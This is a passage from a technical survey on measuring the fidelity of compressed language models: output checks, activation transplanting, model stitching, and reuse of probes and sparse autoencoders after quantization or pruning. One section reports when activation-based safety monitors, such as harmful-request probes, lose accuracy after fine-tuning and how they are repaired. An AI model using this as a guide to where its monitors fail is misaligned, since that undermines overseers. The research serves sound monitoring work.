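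Kennedy and Kennedy give no activation-similarity scores for the models that invented steps. Their one numerical result on fidelity is for another truncated Qwen model, which had a lower next-token loss than one with randomly allocated compression but still invented 0.64 extra steps per query. That lower loss doesn't mean the model was close to its baseline. The study therefore doesn't show whether per-position distance, cosine similarity or CKA would have revealed the failure on real text. A direct test would be to run the procedure prompts through a compressed model and its baseline and compare their hidden states where the wrong steps begin.

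### Checking outputs and transplanting activations

The most direct check on behaviour is to compare outputs. KL divergence and the share of changed answers can be measured on fixed text, ideally text similar to what the compressed model will process in use. Having each model generate its own answer can reveal errors that accumulate over the course of the answer.

These checks need to cover each ability that matters. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether quantized models could continue a repeated pattern and retrieve information from a prompt. With activations rounded to 4 bits on average, accuracy on both tasks was close to zero. Rotating the activations before rounding raised accuracy to 97% on patterns but only 53% on retrieval. Safety also needs its own tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantization method. For all 36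 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

Transplanting activations connects internal fidelity to outputs. As well as inserting the compressed network's hidden states into the baseline, as suggested earlier, one can do the reverse. The resulting KL from the baseline's predictions answers a different question in each case:

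- **Compressed hidden states in the baseline** show the effect of errors made before that layer.
- **Baseline hidden states in the compressed network** show the effect of errors made after it.

If transplanting at layer 16 gave a KL of 0.02 when only the earlier layers were compressed and 0.15 when only the later layers were, compressing the later layers would be more harmful. The two values needn't add up to the KL of the fully compressed network. Chen and colleagues found that later layers of a quantized model make errors that partly cancel those inherited from earlier layers. The baseline's later layers wouldn't make these compensating errors, so a hybrid network that uses them can perform worse than the fully compressed one.

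Activations must be translated before they can be transplanted between networks with different coordinates or widths. Model stitching does this by fitting a map, usually linear, from one network's hidden states to the other's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such maps to transfer steering vectors for the language of a response from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. A successful stitch is weaker evidence of fidelity than a successful direct transplant, because the fitted map can repair some of the damage from compression. It shows that the information is recoverable, but the compressed network's later layers may be unable to recover it without the map.

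### Reusing probes

Using the baseline's linear probe on a compressed network assumes that the direction given by the probe's weights w has the same meaning in both networks. If w is (1, 0), the hidden state (3, 0) scores 3. If compression rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees, this one would become (0, 3) and score 0, although CKA between the two networks would be 1. A high CKA alone therefore doesn't justify reusing probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

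Quantized models normally share the baseline's coordinates, and probes transfer well to them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that call for refusal. Duan then applied the unchanged probes to updated versions of the models and measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

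| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (840 tests) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning (720 tests) | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on a 4-bit model (240 tests) | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 840 quantization tests are not fully independent, because they cover only 28 combinations of model, probe task and quantization method, each tested on six layers with five samples of training data. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If quantization raised every score equally, AUC wouldn't change, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would produce more false alarms.

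*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast on a test that includes harmless requests resembling unsafe ones. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusals lowered the probes' performance by 8.1 points, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

The fine-tuned models in Duan's study had mostly kept the information the probes detected but represented it differently. Duan ran the original and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map from the new hidden states to the old ones. With this map, the original probes regained at least half their lost AUC or exceeded 0.70 in all 111 cases that needed repair. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts failed. The same repair could help with compressed models that have undergone further training.

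### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Evidence on sparse autoencoders is more mixed, partly because researchers use different tests. Gupte and colleagues removed half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with Wanda and compared the original autoencoder with one trained on the pruned model. At layer 12, the original explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream and the new one explained 88.3%. But replacing the hidden states with the original autoencoder's reconstructions changed the predictions less, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.22 for the new one.

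Quantization had little effect on reconstruction. In *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, quantizing Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to 4 bits raised the share of variance that the autoencoders failed to explain by at most 0.0003. According to the paper, however, good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder identifies features correctly.

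*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model predicts text badly. Removing half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda raised perplexity from 64 to 34,020, yet the original autoencoder still explained 97.6% of the variance, compared with 98.9% before pruning. Reconstruction error compares the compressed network's hidden states only with their reconstructions, so, like the REPS score, it doesn't measure how closely they match the baseline's. The paper nevertheless recommends reusing autoencoders on models pruned this heavily with Wanda.

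Comparing individual features token by token is a stricter test. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran Gemma-2-2B and its quantized copies on the same 500,000 tokens and passed their hidden states through the same autoencoder. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the original and the quantized copy correlated above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Mean correlation | Features that survived |
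|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 0.97 | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 0.94 | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 0.89 | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 0.76 | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 0.49 | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved although almost a fifth of the features no longer met the threshold. The threshold makes the damage look more sudden than it was. At 6 bits, almost half the features fell below it, but none had a correlation below 0.5. Duan used plain rounding with one scale for each output of a matrix, and more careful methods should do less damage at the same number of bits.

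Features with weak activations were the least likely to survive. At 6 bits, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. An error of a given size disturbs a weak signal more than a strong one. The autoencoder's overall reconstruction can remain good even when weak features are lost, because they contribute little to the total variance.

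Whether a feature survives pruning doesn't show how much it affects the model's predictions. Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on original and pruned models and matched features by direction. They then removed features one at a time from the original Gemma 3 1B and measured how much its predictions changed. The average KL divergence was 0.695 nats for the 100 best-matched features and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched.
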